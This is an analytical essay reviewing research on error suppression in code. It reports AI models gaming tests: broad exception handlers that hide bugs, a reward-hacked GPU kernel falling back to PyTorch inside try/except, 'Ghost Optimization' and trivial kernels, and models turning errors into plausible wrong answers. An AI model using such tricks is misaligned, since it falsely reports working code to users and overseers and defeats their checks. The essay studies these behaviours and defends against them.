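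AWS makes a different argument against fallback, which applies even when the fallback returns correct values. The essay defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result, as distinct from retrying an operation or switching to another copy of the same service. It says that Amazon almost never uses fallback, and describes an outage from around 2001 to explain why.

Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds next to its products. The data came from a supply-chain database that couldn't keep up with the traffic, so engineers put a cache, a store of recently used answers, on each web server. If a cache failed, that server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped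 because they depended on the same database.

The fallback would have given customers correct shipping speeds if the database had handled the load. It failed because it rarely ran, added load at the worst moment, and broke only when many machines failed at once, which a test of one machine would not have shown. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds, so the example supports leaving out an unimportant feature as much as it supports stopping.

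AWS mainly recommends making the normal path more reliable and letting the caller handle errors. If a fallback is essential, AWS advises running it as often as possible in production, so that engineers find out whether it works before they need it.

### The case for carrying on

Parts of a system will fail, and fault-tolerant design aims to keep the whole system useful when they do. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues describe several established methods in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch and IBM's MVS operating system include software components that detect inconsistent data and try to repair it. The Apache web server runs a pool of worker processes and replaces any that die, so a worker can stop visibly while the service continues.

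Their own method goes much further. Programs written in C often contain memory errors, in which the program reads or writes outside the block of memory set aside for some data. A stray write can corrupt other data or let an attacker run their own code. The researchers built a compiler that adds a check to each memory access. When the program tries to access memory outside a block, the added code discards the write or makes up a value for the read. They called this failure-oblivious computing.

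The made-up values are small integers, most often 0 and 1. They have to vary because a program may keep reading until it finds a particular value. Midnight Commander, a file manager, had a loop that searched past the end of a block for a "/" character and would have run forever if it had never found one.

Rinard and colleagues tested the method on five programs with known memory errors: Midnight Commander, Apache, the mail server Sendmail, and the mail readers Pine and Mutt. They compiled each program in three ways. The ordinary version was open to attack, and the version with standard checks stopped at the first memory error. The failure-oblivious version kept running after memory errors and served its users acceptably in all five programs.

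Pine shows why stopping can be the worse choice. A single email with an unusual "From" field made the other two versions exit before the user could read any mail. Restarting didn't help, because the message was still in the mailbox. The failure-oblivious version cut the field short in the message list, which had no room for all of it anyway, and showed it in full when the user opened the message. Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for work, so the version with standard checks couldn't operate at all.

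The researchers attribute these results to short error propagation distances, meaning an error in one request has little or no effect on later ones. In some programs, the damaged data didn't affect the result. In others, the made-up or shortened data looked like ordinary invalid input, which the program already had code to reject. Mutt, for example, requested a folder with a truncated name from its mail server. The server returned an error because no such folder existed, and Mutt let the user open a different one.

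Rinard and colleagues tested five programs chosen for their known errors, so their results don't establish how often the method would work elsewhere. They expected it to suit numerical programs less well, because one wrong number can spread through most of a calculation. `average_price` is a small program of that kind. They also warn that a program may take a path its programmer never anticipated and produce unacceptable results, and that developers may fix fewer errors once they know that something else will compensate for them. They compare this second risk to the bystander effect, the tendency of people to do less when others might act. Their compiler can log the errors, but they acknowledge that hiding errors is one of the main goals of the work and reduces the incentive to remove them.

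To counter the bystander effect, Rinard and colleagues suggest banning the technique during development. They also consider it less suitable there because the program isn't yet producing useful results and people who can fix the errors are at hand. Shore wants a released program to survive its errors, so the two traditions agree that errors should stop a program under development but not a released one. Neither tradition supports an AI system adding a handler to get past a failing test, because the code is still under development.

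### Faulty handlers in production systems

People have long written code that hides errors, and Yuan and colleagues measured some of the damage. They studied 198 randomly sampled failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. In 48 of these failures, which they call catastrophic, all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost data.

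In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. They break down as follows:

- In 25 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or did nothing except log it.
- In 8 per cent, a handler that caught too many kinds of exception shut down the whole cluster of machines.
- In 2 per cent, the handler contained a note such as "TODO", because nobody had finished it.
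- In 23 per cent, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed it.
- In 34 per cent, the bug was complex, and finding it required an understanding of how the system worked.

In all but one of the cases where a handler ignored an error, it still logged the error. For example, when a section of a table grew too large, HBase removed the record of the old section and split the data into new ones. If the split failed, the handler logged "split failed" and carried on. By then the old section was gone and the new ones didn't exist, so the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by retrying the split inside the handler.

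A broad handler can also do damage by stopping a program over an error it should survive. In HDFS, each storage machine registers with a central server when it starts. The developers wanted a machine to exit if it was running the wrong version of the software, but their handler caught every kind of error, so a brief fault in the central server shut down every storage machine.

These figures cover only failures, and the researchers point out that their study did not capture the many errors the software handled correctly. HBase accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. Faulty error handling was also much less common in the milder failures, playing a part in 25 per cent of them.

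Cassandra, another distributed database, had the best record. Its developers mostly passed exceptions up to the top of the call chain and handled them there. Only 2 of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic, and it had the fewest bugs per handler of nine systems the researchers later checked. One careful project isn't enough to prove that the practice caused this result, but it is what we would expect if the fail-fast argument is right.

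### Why the handler alone doesn't settle the matter

A reviewer who finds `except Exception: return 0` can't tell from the code alone whether its author was trying to cheat. The same line could have come from a programmer who chose 0 after reading the specification, a programmer who typed it as a stopgap, or a language model that produced it to get past a failing test.

Comments don't reliably distinguish suppression from sound defensive code either. The developer who wrote the HBase comment "Will never happen" believed it but was wrong. In CloudStack, a system for managing cloud servers, Yuan and colleagues found an empty handler with the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." They also found five empty handlers in their own research code, which they had written only because Java code doesn't compile if certain exceptions are left unhandled.

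The consequences of a handler can be as hard to judge as the intent behind it. The same researchers wrote a program called Aspirator that searches code for empty, log-only, unfinished and overly broad handlers. It produced 615 warnings in nine systems. The researchers established that 121 were bugs and 115 were false alarms, often because the code just after an empty handler checked whether the operation had worked. For the other 379, about six in ten, they couldn't determine the handler's consequences without expert knowledge of the system.

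The systems' developers confirmed or fixed 58 of the 87 unclear cases reported to them and rejected 17. Most of the suspicions were therefore justified, but people who knew the system still overruled a fair number. Automatic rules that flag broad handlers can likewise flag code that those people would not consider a problem.

The information a reviewer needs is usually spread across the whole repository. In *CATCHALL*, Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) traced the function calls connected with 120,000 exception handlers from 3,200 Android projects. The average trace was 7.2 levels deep and ran through 5.7 files. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees very little of that code.

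The tool CatchAll gives a language model the trace of function calls, a list of the exceptions that particular library functions tend to raise, and a pattern drawn from similar handlers in other code before the model writes a handler. Tao and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 100 places in four projects, using tests that trigger the relevant exception. The model's handlers passed in 13 per cent of cases when it had only the code snippet, and in 29 per cent when it had everything CatchAll supplied. Removing the call traces reduced the latter figure to 23 per cent, and removing the list of exceptions reduced it to 9 per cent.

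GPT-4o is an old model, so the differences between these conditions are more informative than the pass rates. Those differences suggest that context from the rest of the repository helps, but that knowing which exceptions a library function can raise helps more. The six-point effect of the call traces is uncertain because there were only 100 cases.

One of their examples comes from the WordPress app for Android. The app requests a post's text from its editor, and the call passes through three files before it reaches the function that can fail. Given only the snippet, the model wrote a handler that caught every `Exception` and printed the stack trace. With the information from CatchAll, it caught `RuntimeException` and fetched the text with another method already in the app.

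The second handler gives the app something to work with, but it isn't clearly right. The exception occurs if a text field on the screen doesn't exist when the app tries to read it. If that can happen in normal use, for instance while a screen is closing, fetching the text another way is sensible. If it can happen only because another part of the app called the editor too early, the handler hides a bug. Two of the study's three measures can't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare each handler with the one the project's developers wrote.

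## How common suppression is in AI-written code

No published study seems to have measured how often AI-written code passes a test because it suppressed an error. Measuring this would require the code, its tests and a way to make each operation fail. This is rarely practical with public code, so researchers usually count either suspicious exception handlers or programs that run but give wrong answers. These counts are useful but imprecise, since a suspicious handler may be sound and a wrong answer may have another cause.

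### Broad handlers in public projects

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which examined 302,579 commits (recorded sets of changes to a project) in 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign, such as the author name "Cursor Agent", that one of five AI coding assistants had helped to write it. The researchers ran automatic checkers on the changed files before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if the problem was new and was on a line the commit had changed.

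Broad exception handling was the most common problem, with 41,374 cases. All were in Python code, where they made up 14.9 per cent of the problems. In one case, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote a bare `except: pass` around the code that loads a data file in ArchiveBox, a project with more than 27,000 stars on GitHub. The handler was fixed a few hours later.

The 14.9 per cent is a share of warnings, not of code. At most 8.5 per cent of the commits introduced a broad handler, because that is the share that introduced any "code smell", the category that includes broad handlers. Sound handlers, like the outermost one in the web server, can also trigger the warnings.

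Liu and colleagues' count shows that AI assistants put broad handlers into real projects in large numbers, but without human-written commits for comparison, it can't show that they do so more than people. Broad handling might well top the list for human Python code too. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), although the researchers don't give this comparison for broad handlers alone.

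### AI-written and human-written files compared

Parris did compare the two. His checklist, AIRA, is built around failure truthfulness, which means that a system's visible outputs match its internal success or failure and don't leave a failure ambiguous or mask a degraded result. A function that handles every normal input correctly still lacks failure truthfulness if it reports success when the disk is full.

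A scanner applies 13 of the 15 checks, and the other two need a human reviewer. The scanner follows fixed rules, so it always gives the same result for the same file. It rates a finding as high severity if the code clearly conceals a failure, medium if the code is ambiguous in a risky way, and low for scattered fallbacks that may be acceptable in context.

For his main comparison, Parris scanned 955 AI-attributed files and 955 human-written ones in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The AI files came from a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan describe in *AIDev* (2026). The dataset contains 932,791 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Collection ended on 1 August 2025, so the comparison excludes agents released since. The human files came from GitHub pull requests that showed no sign of AI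 use. Parris matched them to the AI files by language and size, and took at most four from any one project.

The AI files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files 231. That is 0.435 per file against 0.242, a ratio of 1.80. The AI rate was higher in all three languages:

| Language | AI files, high-severity findings per file | Human files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
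| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |

The overall ratio makes it look as if AI code conceals failures more often in every way. The results for individual checks are much less uniform:

| Check | Failures in AI files | Failures in human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exception handling | 263 | 185 |
| Safety relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |
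| Degraded results presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Fallback control | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |

The AI files failed the exception-handling check 42 per cent more often than the human files. The two groups did about equally well on fallback control and ambiguous return values, and the human files did worse on background tasks. The data therefore support the claim that AI code has more broad handlers, but not that it has more silent fallbacks.

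The comparison's published results don't rule out such an excess either. A handler that catches everything and returns 0.0 is a silent fallback, but the scanner may count it under exception handling, since that check covers exceptions that the code swallows or neutralises. The results also omit the check for code that returns success after a critical failure, which is the scanner's closest match to a false success message.

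The ratio of 1.80 counts only high-severity findings, so it may leave out fallbacks and ambiguous return values. When Parris used the same scanner on a group of company systems, every fallback finding was low severity and every finding about ambiguous return values was medium. The published results also omit seven of the 13 automatic checks, and six of those seven produced only high-severity findings in the company systems. They cover problems such as false success messages, switches that bypass a safeguard, and retries that might repeat a write. Some of the excess could come from these checks, but the published figures don't show how much.

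Even in exception handling, AI and human code differ only in degree. If each failure in the table represents one file, which the paper doesn't state, about 28 per cent of the AI files and 19 per cent of the human files failed the exception-handling check.

### The pilot and the company systems

In an earlier pilot, Parris compared 300 AI files with 300 human files, with 100 files per language in each group. The AI files had 0.267 high-severity findings per file and the human files had 0.203, a ratio of 1.32. JavaScript accounted for more than the whole difference, with 0.54 findings per AI file and 0.17 per human file. The Python rates were nearly equal, at 0.11 for AI files and 0.12 for human files.

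In TypeScript, the human files looked worse, at 0.32 against 0.15 for the AI files, but a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 human findings. Without that file, the human rate fell to 0.10. The human TypeScript files came from only six projects, so Parris also drew random groups of six projects from the AI side. The AI average matched or exceeded the corrected human average in 51 per cent of the draws, about as often as expected by chance.

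To fix this weakness, the larger study drew its human files from 279 projects instead of 21. But the two studies disagree about Python. The pilot found similar rates in AI and human code, while the larger study found a higher AI-to-human ratio for Python than for the other two languages. The human rate hardly changed (0.12 and 0.129), but the AI rate rose from 0.11 to 0.293, even though both sets of AI files came from AIDev. The pilot's AI rate for Python is based on only 11 findings, so a few files could have changed it substantially.

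The AI files in the larger study came from only 135 projects, averaging about seven files each. Files in one project often share the same habits or the same instructions to the agent, so the 955 files provide less independent evidence than 955 unrelated files would. Parris gives no margin of error for the ratio of 1.80. The AI files also failed the exception-handling check more often in the pilot, by 61 to 43, so the direction of that result is more reassuring.

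The idea for AIRA came from company systems that developers were building with AI tools. Parris scanned six of them and got 4,120 findings in 1,643 files. Broad exception suppression was the most common type, with 1,239 findings, and fallbacks accounted for another 681. One system dominates these totals, with 1.12 high-severity findings per file. The other five together had 0.42, close to the rate for AI files in the public comparison.

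This audit has no comparison with human-written code, and Parris chose the systems because he had noticed the pattern in them. He also left out a seventh system because its developers had already repaired many known errors. The audit shows that the pattern can be widespread in a working codebase, but not how widespread it is elsewhere.

### What the AIRA comparison leaves open

Parris wrote the study alone and used his own scanner, with checks he designed after seeing the pattern he wanted to detect. That is a reasonable way to develop a tool, but somebody else needs to repeat the comparison with a different scanner. The severity ratings come from rules of thumb, and Parris warns that some flagged patterns are intentional and need human review. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem with Aspirator.

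The data are also observational. People may give agents different work from what they do themselves, such as scripts that call outside services, which need more exception handling whoever writes them. Matching files by language and size doesn't control for this. On the other hand, some of the "human" files may contain undeclared AI code, which would make the real gap between AI and human code larger than the measured one. Parris suspects that training on human approval causes the excess, but counts from finished files can't test that.

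Parris also didn't run any of the code, which matters more for anyone judging a passing result. He didn't check whether the flagged handlers had ever produced a wrong result, or whether any file had passed its tests because of those handlers.

### Can AI code have both too little error handling and too much?

Other research has found that AI-written code has too little protection against errors. In *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) gave 230 Java tasks from open-source projects to four small language models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeekCoder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion. All four date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Of the programs that compiled, the researchers judged 43.1 per cent less robust than the human-written version and 14.1 per cent more robust.

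The measure behind these percentages deals with conditions, such as `x > 5` in an `if` statement. If A is the set of conditions in the model's program and B the set in the human one, the index is

RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B|) / |B| − 1,

where |A ∩ B| is the number of conditions the two programs share and |A \ B| is the number found only in the model's program. The researchers set the weight α to 1. The two terms in the bracket then add up to |A|, so the index reduces to |A| / |B| − 1. A negative value simply means that the model wrote fewer conditions than the human. A program with two useless checks would score the same as a human program with two essential ones.

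The researchers also read 400 of the low-scoring programs by hand. Over 90 per cent of the problems they found were missing checks, most often for null, Java's counterpart to Python's `None`. Missing exception handling, including around file operations that needed it, was much rarer.

This result and the AIRA result can both be true, because a missing check and a broad handler can occur in the same function:

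```python
def first_price(rows):
    try:
        return float(rows[0]["price"])
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

The function never checks whether `rows` is empty, and its broad exception handler hides the resulting error. A count of missing conditions would include this function, and a scanner for broad handlers would flag it. Adding `if not rows:` with a deliberate response would handle the expected case and still let real bugs raise exceptions.

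The Java study provides little evidence about handlers because only about 3 per cent of the programs contained a `try` block, whether a model or a human had written them. With roughly 150 to 170 compiled programs per model, that is about five programs each, far too few to detect a difference like the one Parris reports. Li and colleagues also tested small models on single methods of at most 300 tokens, whereas Parris scanned whole files produced with 2025 agents. Newer models may write more handlers than older ones, but the two studies are too different to establish a trend.

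They also define good code differently. Li and colleagues tried a prompt meant to make programs more robust, which told the models to "avoid throwing exceptions if possible". A model that followed this literally could produce the silent fallbacks that AIRA counts as failures.

### Generic exceptions in Java code

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) is easy to mistake for evidence of suppression. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler had five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and OpenCoder-8B) solve 4,442 Java tasks, then analysed the results with SonarQube, a code checker. They work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube, so *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes the study as vendor-authored.

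The researchers report that generic exceptions were a common problem. But the rule behind this finding is about raising exceptions, not catching them. In Python, the equivalent would be:

```python
raise Exception("price is not a number")
```

This code reports its failure, so it isn't suppression. The complaint is that the exception type is too general and that `ValueError` would be better. But generic exceptions can indirectly encourage suppression, because a caller who wants to handle this one error has to write a broad handler.

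Another category in the study, closer to suppression, covers bugs in which code swallows an exception, fails to pass it on or misuses a `finally` block. These made up between 11.6 and 16.8 per cent of each model's bugs, or roughly 35 to 70 cases per model across all 4,442 programs, which is fewer than two per hundred programs. The tasks varied in complexity, and the researchers don't break this category down by type of task. The study had no human baseline.

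Sabra and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's test scores and the number of problems in its code, but with five models they could have detected only a very strong one. Their figure of 1.45 to 2.11 problems per passing task includes problems in failing programs, because they divided all the problems by the estimated number of passing programs. They nevertheless describe it as a measure of code that passed its tests.

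### Error handling and later changes to the code

When a study compares files from different projects, the AI and the humans may have been doing different tasks. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* by deleting the bodies of human-written functions and asking an agent to fill them in. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the original behaviour. They then gave an agent a second task, such as fixing a bug, and had it start once from the human version and once from the agent version.

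The four models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, usually did worse when they started from agent code rather than human code. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from a success rate of 45.2 per cent to 32.0 per cent on a set of long professional tasks. GPT-5 did slightly better from agent code on the same tasks, at 39.8 against 39.0 per cent. Across all models and tasks, one starting point led to success and the other to failure in 454 cases, and the human code was the better starting point in 64.3 per cent of them.

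The researchers then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would do better. The clearest signals were differences in input validation and error handling between the agent code and the human code, while conventional measures of complexity mostly didn't predict the outcome. Both versions had passed the same tests, so the tests didn't catch differences that mattered later.

This is good evidence that error handling in agent code deserves attention even after the code passes its tests, but it doesn't show that suppression caused the later failures. A difference in error handling could be an extra handler, a missing one or a change in which exception the code raises. Patel and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so some differences between individual outcomes will be due to chance.

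There still seems to be no large study devoted to exception handling in agents' pull requests. The most useful one would compare agent and human solutions to the same tasks, count the exception handlers in both, and test how those handlers respond when the operations they cover fail.

### Programs that run but give the wrong answer

People often use "silent failure" for any fault that produces no visible error, which covers much more than suppressed exceptions. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* for repairs that pass their functional checks but leave or create a security hole. They examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent systems, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, and confirmed 170 such cases. In one example, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input. The agent added a length check and renamed some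 variables but kept the dangerous command. The tests used only harmless input, so the repair passed. There was no exception for a handler to hide, so the 170 cases don't measure how common error suppression is.

A small trial by Jamie Twiss in *IEEE Spectrum*, a technology magazine, comes closer. Twiss runs Carrington Labs, which builds risk models for lenders. birdwatcher (2026) quotes him as writing that recent models often produce code that seems to run successfully but doesn't do its job, because the models have removed safety checks or faked output in the expected format.

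Twiss tested this with a bug that no change to the code could properly fix. A Python program tried to read a data column that didn't exist, as hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) explains. Unlike the misspelt column name in `average_price`, this one had no correct replacement, so the honest response was to point out that the column was missing. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), a newsletter account of the article, reports that Twiss tried nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude. GPT-4 gave a good response in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine. GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong solution every time.

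A change from ten successes to none is too large to be chance, so the models did respond differently to this request. But repeating one request ten times is weak evidence about other requests, and the same person set the task and judged the answers. The trial also doesn't isolate exception handling, since a model can avoid a missing-column error without a handler by inventing a value or using another column. The trial does show that a model can turn a useful error into a believable wrong answer when it hasn't been given a correct way to make the program run.

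*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) gives a better idea of how often this happens across a range of tasks. Agents wrote programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, so every answer had a known correct value. The setups differed in the information and retries the agents got. Of the programs that ran, 46 of 71 gave a wrong result in the worst setup, compared with 18 of 87 in the best.

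Most of the errors in the worst setup came from selecting the wrong data, and others involved wrong units or results of the wrong shape. These mistakes can all occur without a broad exception handler, so the error rates don't measure suppression. They do give an idea of how little a clean run proves, since every one of these programs would have passed a test that only checks for exceptions.

In one setup, an agent whose program had failed to run received a diagnosis of the error and could repair the program. This happened 20 times. All 20 repaired programs ran, and 14 gave the correct result. In the other six, the repair replaced an obvious failure with a wrong figure that could be detected only by comparing it with the official statistics.

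## Why training on test results can favour suppression

Counting the exception handlers in finished code doesn't show why a model wrote them. One possible cause is the test-based reward, whose effect on suppression is simple enough to work out on paper.

### When a handler raises the score

Take a function that fails some of its tests, and wrap its whole body in a broad handler that returns a default value. The handler does nothing unless an exception would otherwise leave the function, so most test results stay the same. A test that passes without triggering an exception still passes, and a test that fails because of a wrong value still fails. In a suite of n tests, only two groups change:

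- a is the number of tests that fail because of an exception but would accept the default value. The handler turns these into passes.
- b is the number of passing tests that require an exception the handler would swallow. The handler turns these into failures.

The share of tests passed therefore changes by

(a − b) / n.

In the CSV example, tests 1 and 2 count towards a and the missing-file test counts towards b, so the change is (2 − 1)/5, the rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

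When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, suppression raises it whenever it makes more failing tests pass than it breaks passing ones. An all-or-nothing reward is stricter, because suppression raises it only if every failing test passes with the default value and no passing test breaks. A single test that requires 12.5 instead of the default 0.0 keeps the reward at 0, and so does a single failure-path test that the handler breaks.

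These conditions compare the handler with leaving the bug alone, but a model can also try to fix the bug. Let f be the number of failing tests and p the chance that an attempted fix works, and assume that a failed attempt leaves the score where it was. The attempt gains p × f tests on average and the handler gains a − b. Under a pass-rate reward, the handler therefore does better on average if

p < (a − b) / f.

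With all five CSV tests, f is 3, so the handler scores higher on average only if the model would fix the bug less than a third of the time. With only tests 1 to 3, a and f are both 2 and b is 0, so the handler scores higher on average unless the fix is certain to work. Training on test results therefore favours suppression most when the task is hard and the tests are weak.

A model can also attempt the fix and wrap it in a handler. If b is zero, the handler causes no test failures when the fix works and may make some tests pass when it doesn't. Weak tests can therefore reward a general habit of adding handlers, even around correct code. If b is above zero, the handler makes b tests fail even when the fix is perfect.

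The usual quality check on training tasks doesn't remove the tests that make this possible. *The Verification Horizon* describes a system that builds tasks from GitHub pull requests and requires each grading script to fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. Test 1 would meet both requirements, since it fails with a `KeyError` and passes once somebody corrects the column name. The Qwen Team acknowledges that this check doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions.

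Hard tasks also tend to have worse tests. The Qwen Team compared task quality with how often one of its models solved each task, and found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among the tasks the model never solved. Some tasks with a small p may therefore be hard because their tests or instructions are faulty.

### One training update

In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight solutions to a task passed. Suppose none of the eight fixes the bug, and the two pass only because an exception handler returns a default value that satisfies every test. The two still get an advantage of about +1.73 each, and the six that crash get about −0.58 each.

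The group contains no working fix for the update to reinforce. The update instead makes everything in the two passing solutions more likely, including the handler and the broken calculation it hides, and makes the six crashing solutions less likely, even if one was a single character away from a correct fix.

If some of the other six solutions do fix the bug, the handlers gain less:

| Real fixes among the other six | Mean reward | Advantage of each passing solution | Advantage of each failing solution |
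|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 | none fail |

A solution with a handler gets the same advantage as a real fix in every row, because both pass the tests. As the model gets better at the task, the update reinforces handlers less, but it never penalizes them.

A pass-rate reward can favour suppression just as strongly when the gain is much smaller. If the two solutions with handlers score 0.6 and the other six score 0.4, as in the CSV example, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gain, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. When nothing else in the group does better, passing one extra test out of five counts as much as passing all five instead of none.

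One update changes a model only slightly, so a habit would take many groups like this to form. Training can reinforce a handler only after the model has written one, so reinforcement learning can amplify suppression that a model already produces occasionally, but the first examples have to come from somewhere else.

### The GPU-kernel fallback

The clearest published case involves GPU kernels. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. The researchers were at Stanford and Cognition AI, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Their tasks came largely from KernelBench, a benchmark in which each task supplies a working program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asks for a faster kernel that gives the same results. They scored each kernel as

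S = 0.3 × C + C × (T_baseline / T_kernel),

where C is 1 if the results match PyTorch's on random inputs and 0 if they don't, and the T values are running times.

In early experiments with a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the team saw the model put a broken kernel inside a `try` block and call PyTorch from the handler. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```python
def forward(self, x):
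    try:
        return custom_relu(x)    # the new kernel, which is broken
    except Exception:
        print("kernel failed, using PyTorch")
        return torch.relu(x)
```

The broken kernel alone would score 0. With the fallback, the program gets the right answer from PyTorch at roughly PyTorch's speed, so it scores about 1.3 if the failed attempt takes little time. A working kernel with no fallback can score less than that. Cognition's own account, *Kevin-32B* by Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), includes a series of attempts at one task in which the first correct kernel ran at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed, which would score 0.9 under the same formula. The model later improved that kernel to 9.61 times PyTorch's speed.

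This case meets the strict condition for an all-or-nothing reward. PyTorch's answer passes every test that the broken kernel fails, and no test requires an exception. The grading didn't check which code had produced the answer.

The published example also prints a message that the kernel failed to compile and the program is using the default instead. The message had no effect on the score, but anyone who read the output would have learned about the failure. This makes an intent to deceive less obvious, although the prompt printed in the paper forbids using PyTorch's ready-made modules for the calculation.

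Baronio and colleagues' explanation of the habit matches the worked update. When a task is too hard for the model, a hacked kernel may be the only response with a positive reward, so training reinforces it disproportionately. Their single-turn training sampled 16 responses per task. If exactly one of the 16 gets a positive reward and the rest get zero, its advantage is about +3.9, whatever the size of the reward.

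The evidence supports this account, with some limits. The fallback came from the 7-billion-parameter model, not from the finished Kevin-32B, which the team trained from the larger QwQ-32B. The paper calls reward hacking in the early experiments "frequent" and the blog post mentions "several instances", but neither gives a rate for the handler or describes how its frequency changed during training. Both accounts also come from the same team. They establish that the reward favoured the fallback, but not that it caused the model to start using it. The small model had already learned from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1 and may have picked up the pattern there.

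Another result from the same project is more relevant to tests that check only that no exception is raised. When the team gave partial rewards to kernels that merely compiled or ran, the models concentrated on those steps and produced, for example, kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. The team dropped the partial rewards.

### Fixes and later kernel studies

Baronio and colleagues responded to the fallback by giving a reward of 0 to any kernel containing `try` or `except`. They applied the same penalty to kernels that used PyTorch's neural-network modules or the word `pass`, which the small model had used in a class that simply inherited the PyTorch version. They also switched to the larger model, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. The larger model still took a shortcut, writing kernels for simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones in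 PyTorch, until the team banned this too with stricter checks.

A ban on `try` can work for kernels, which rarely need an exception handler. In ordinary software, it would also penalise sound code, such as the download function with retries or the outermost handler of a web server.

It also misses fallbacks that involve no exception. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe one that they call "Ghost Optimization". The code checks a condition that is always true, runs the ordinary PyTorch operation and never reaches the new kernel. The researchers, at the company Makora, were training GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. Their reward for a correct kernel with speedup s was

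R = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)),

and an incorrect kernel got 0. A fallback that merely matched the baseline's speed would earn 0.55 out of a maximum of 1, while an honest kernel would have to run about three times as fast as the baseline to earn 0.9.

Makora used two checks. First, a program followed the names in the code from its starting point to see whether they led to a custom kernel. If they did, GPT-5 examined the code for known kinds of hack and could also flag new ones. The first check, as the researchers describe it, would not catch Ghost Optimization alone, because the unused branch still names the kernel. It would also pass code whose kernel is inside a failing `try` block, for the same reason, so catching either fallback depends on GPT-5.

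*TritonRL* (2025) similarly combines a rule-based checker, which looks for real calls to Triton kernels and flags reliance on PyTorch modules, with a language model that judges whether the code does what the task asked.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, criticise *TritonRL*'s AI judge as imprecise. Their own system records which Triton kernels start when the code runs, and marks a solution incorrect if none do. This catches code that falls back to PyTorch when its kernel fails to compile. It could miss code whose kernel starts and then fails, or code that runs a trivial kernel alongside the PyTorch call.

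They also report one of the few rates in this area. AutoTriton, an earlier model, earned no reward in training for code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. About 10 per cent of its solutions to KernelBench's first level were still hacks, for instance because the code defined a kernel but never called it. This figure covers all kinds of hack, so the share that used an exception handler could be much smaller, even zero.

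Liu and colleagues trained the same model with and without their check for fake kernels. Without the check, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the version trained with it kept improving and ended up well ahead. The researchers applied the check when evaluating both versions, so fake kernels didn't inflate either result. This is good evidence that rewarding fake kernels keeps a model from learning to write real ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fallbacks that use exceptions.

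The model could also meet the requirement that its kernel run by writing a trivial one. In one example, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014 per cent of the program's GPU time, and PyTorch did almost everything else. The team added a reward equal to the kernel's share of GPU time and discarded many training samples in which that share was low. Together, these changes substantially increased the proportion of kernels that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

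### Other explanations for the habit

Kernel training shows that a reward can favour suppression, but handlers in everyday AI-written code may have other causes. Developers usually train a coding model in stages. The model first learns to predict text and code, much of it written by people, and then often learns from example answers. Later stages may use human ratings, test results or both. Suppression could come from any of these stages or from the prompt.

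Parris suggests that human ratings are responsible. His "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" assumes that people penalise a program that crashes much more than one that returns a wrong or degraded result. Training on their ratings would then favour code that seems to work under the conditions a rater is likely to try. This is plausible, because a rater who runs a script once and sees no error has in effect manually run a test that checks only for exceptions. But raters who read the code might mark down a broad handler, so the effect depends on who the raters are and what they check.

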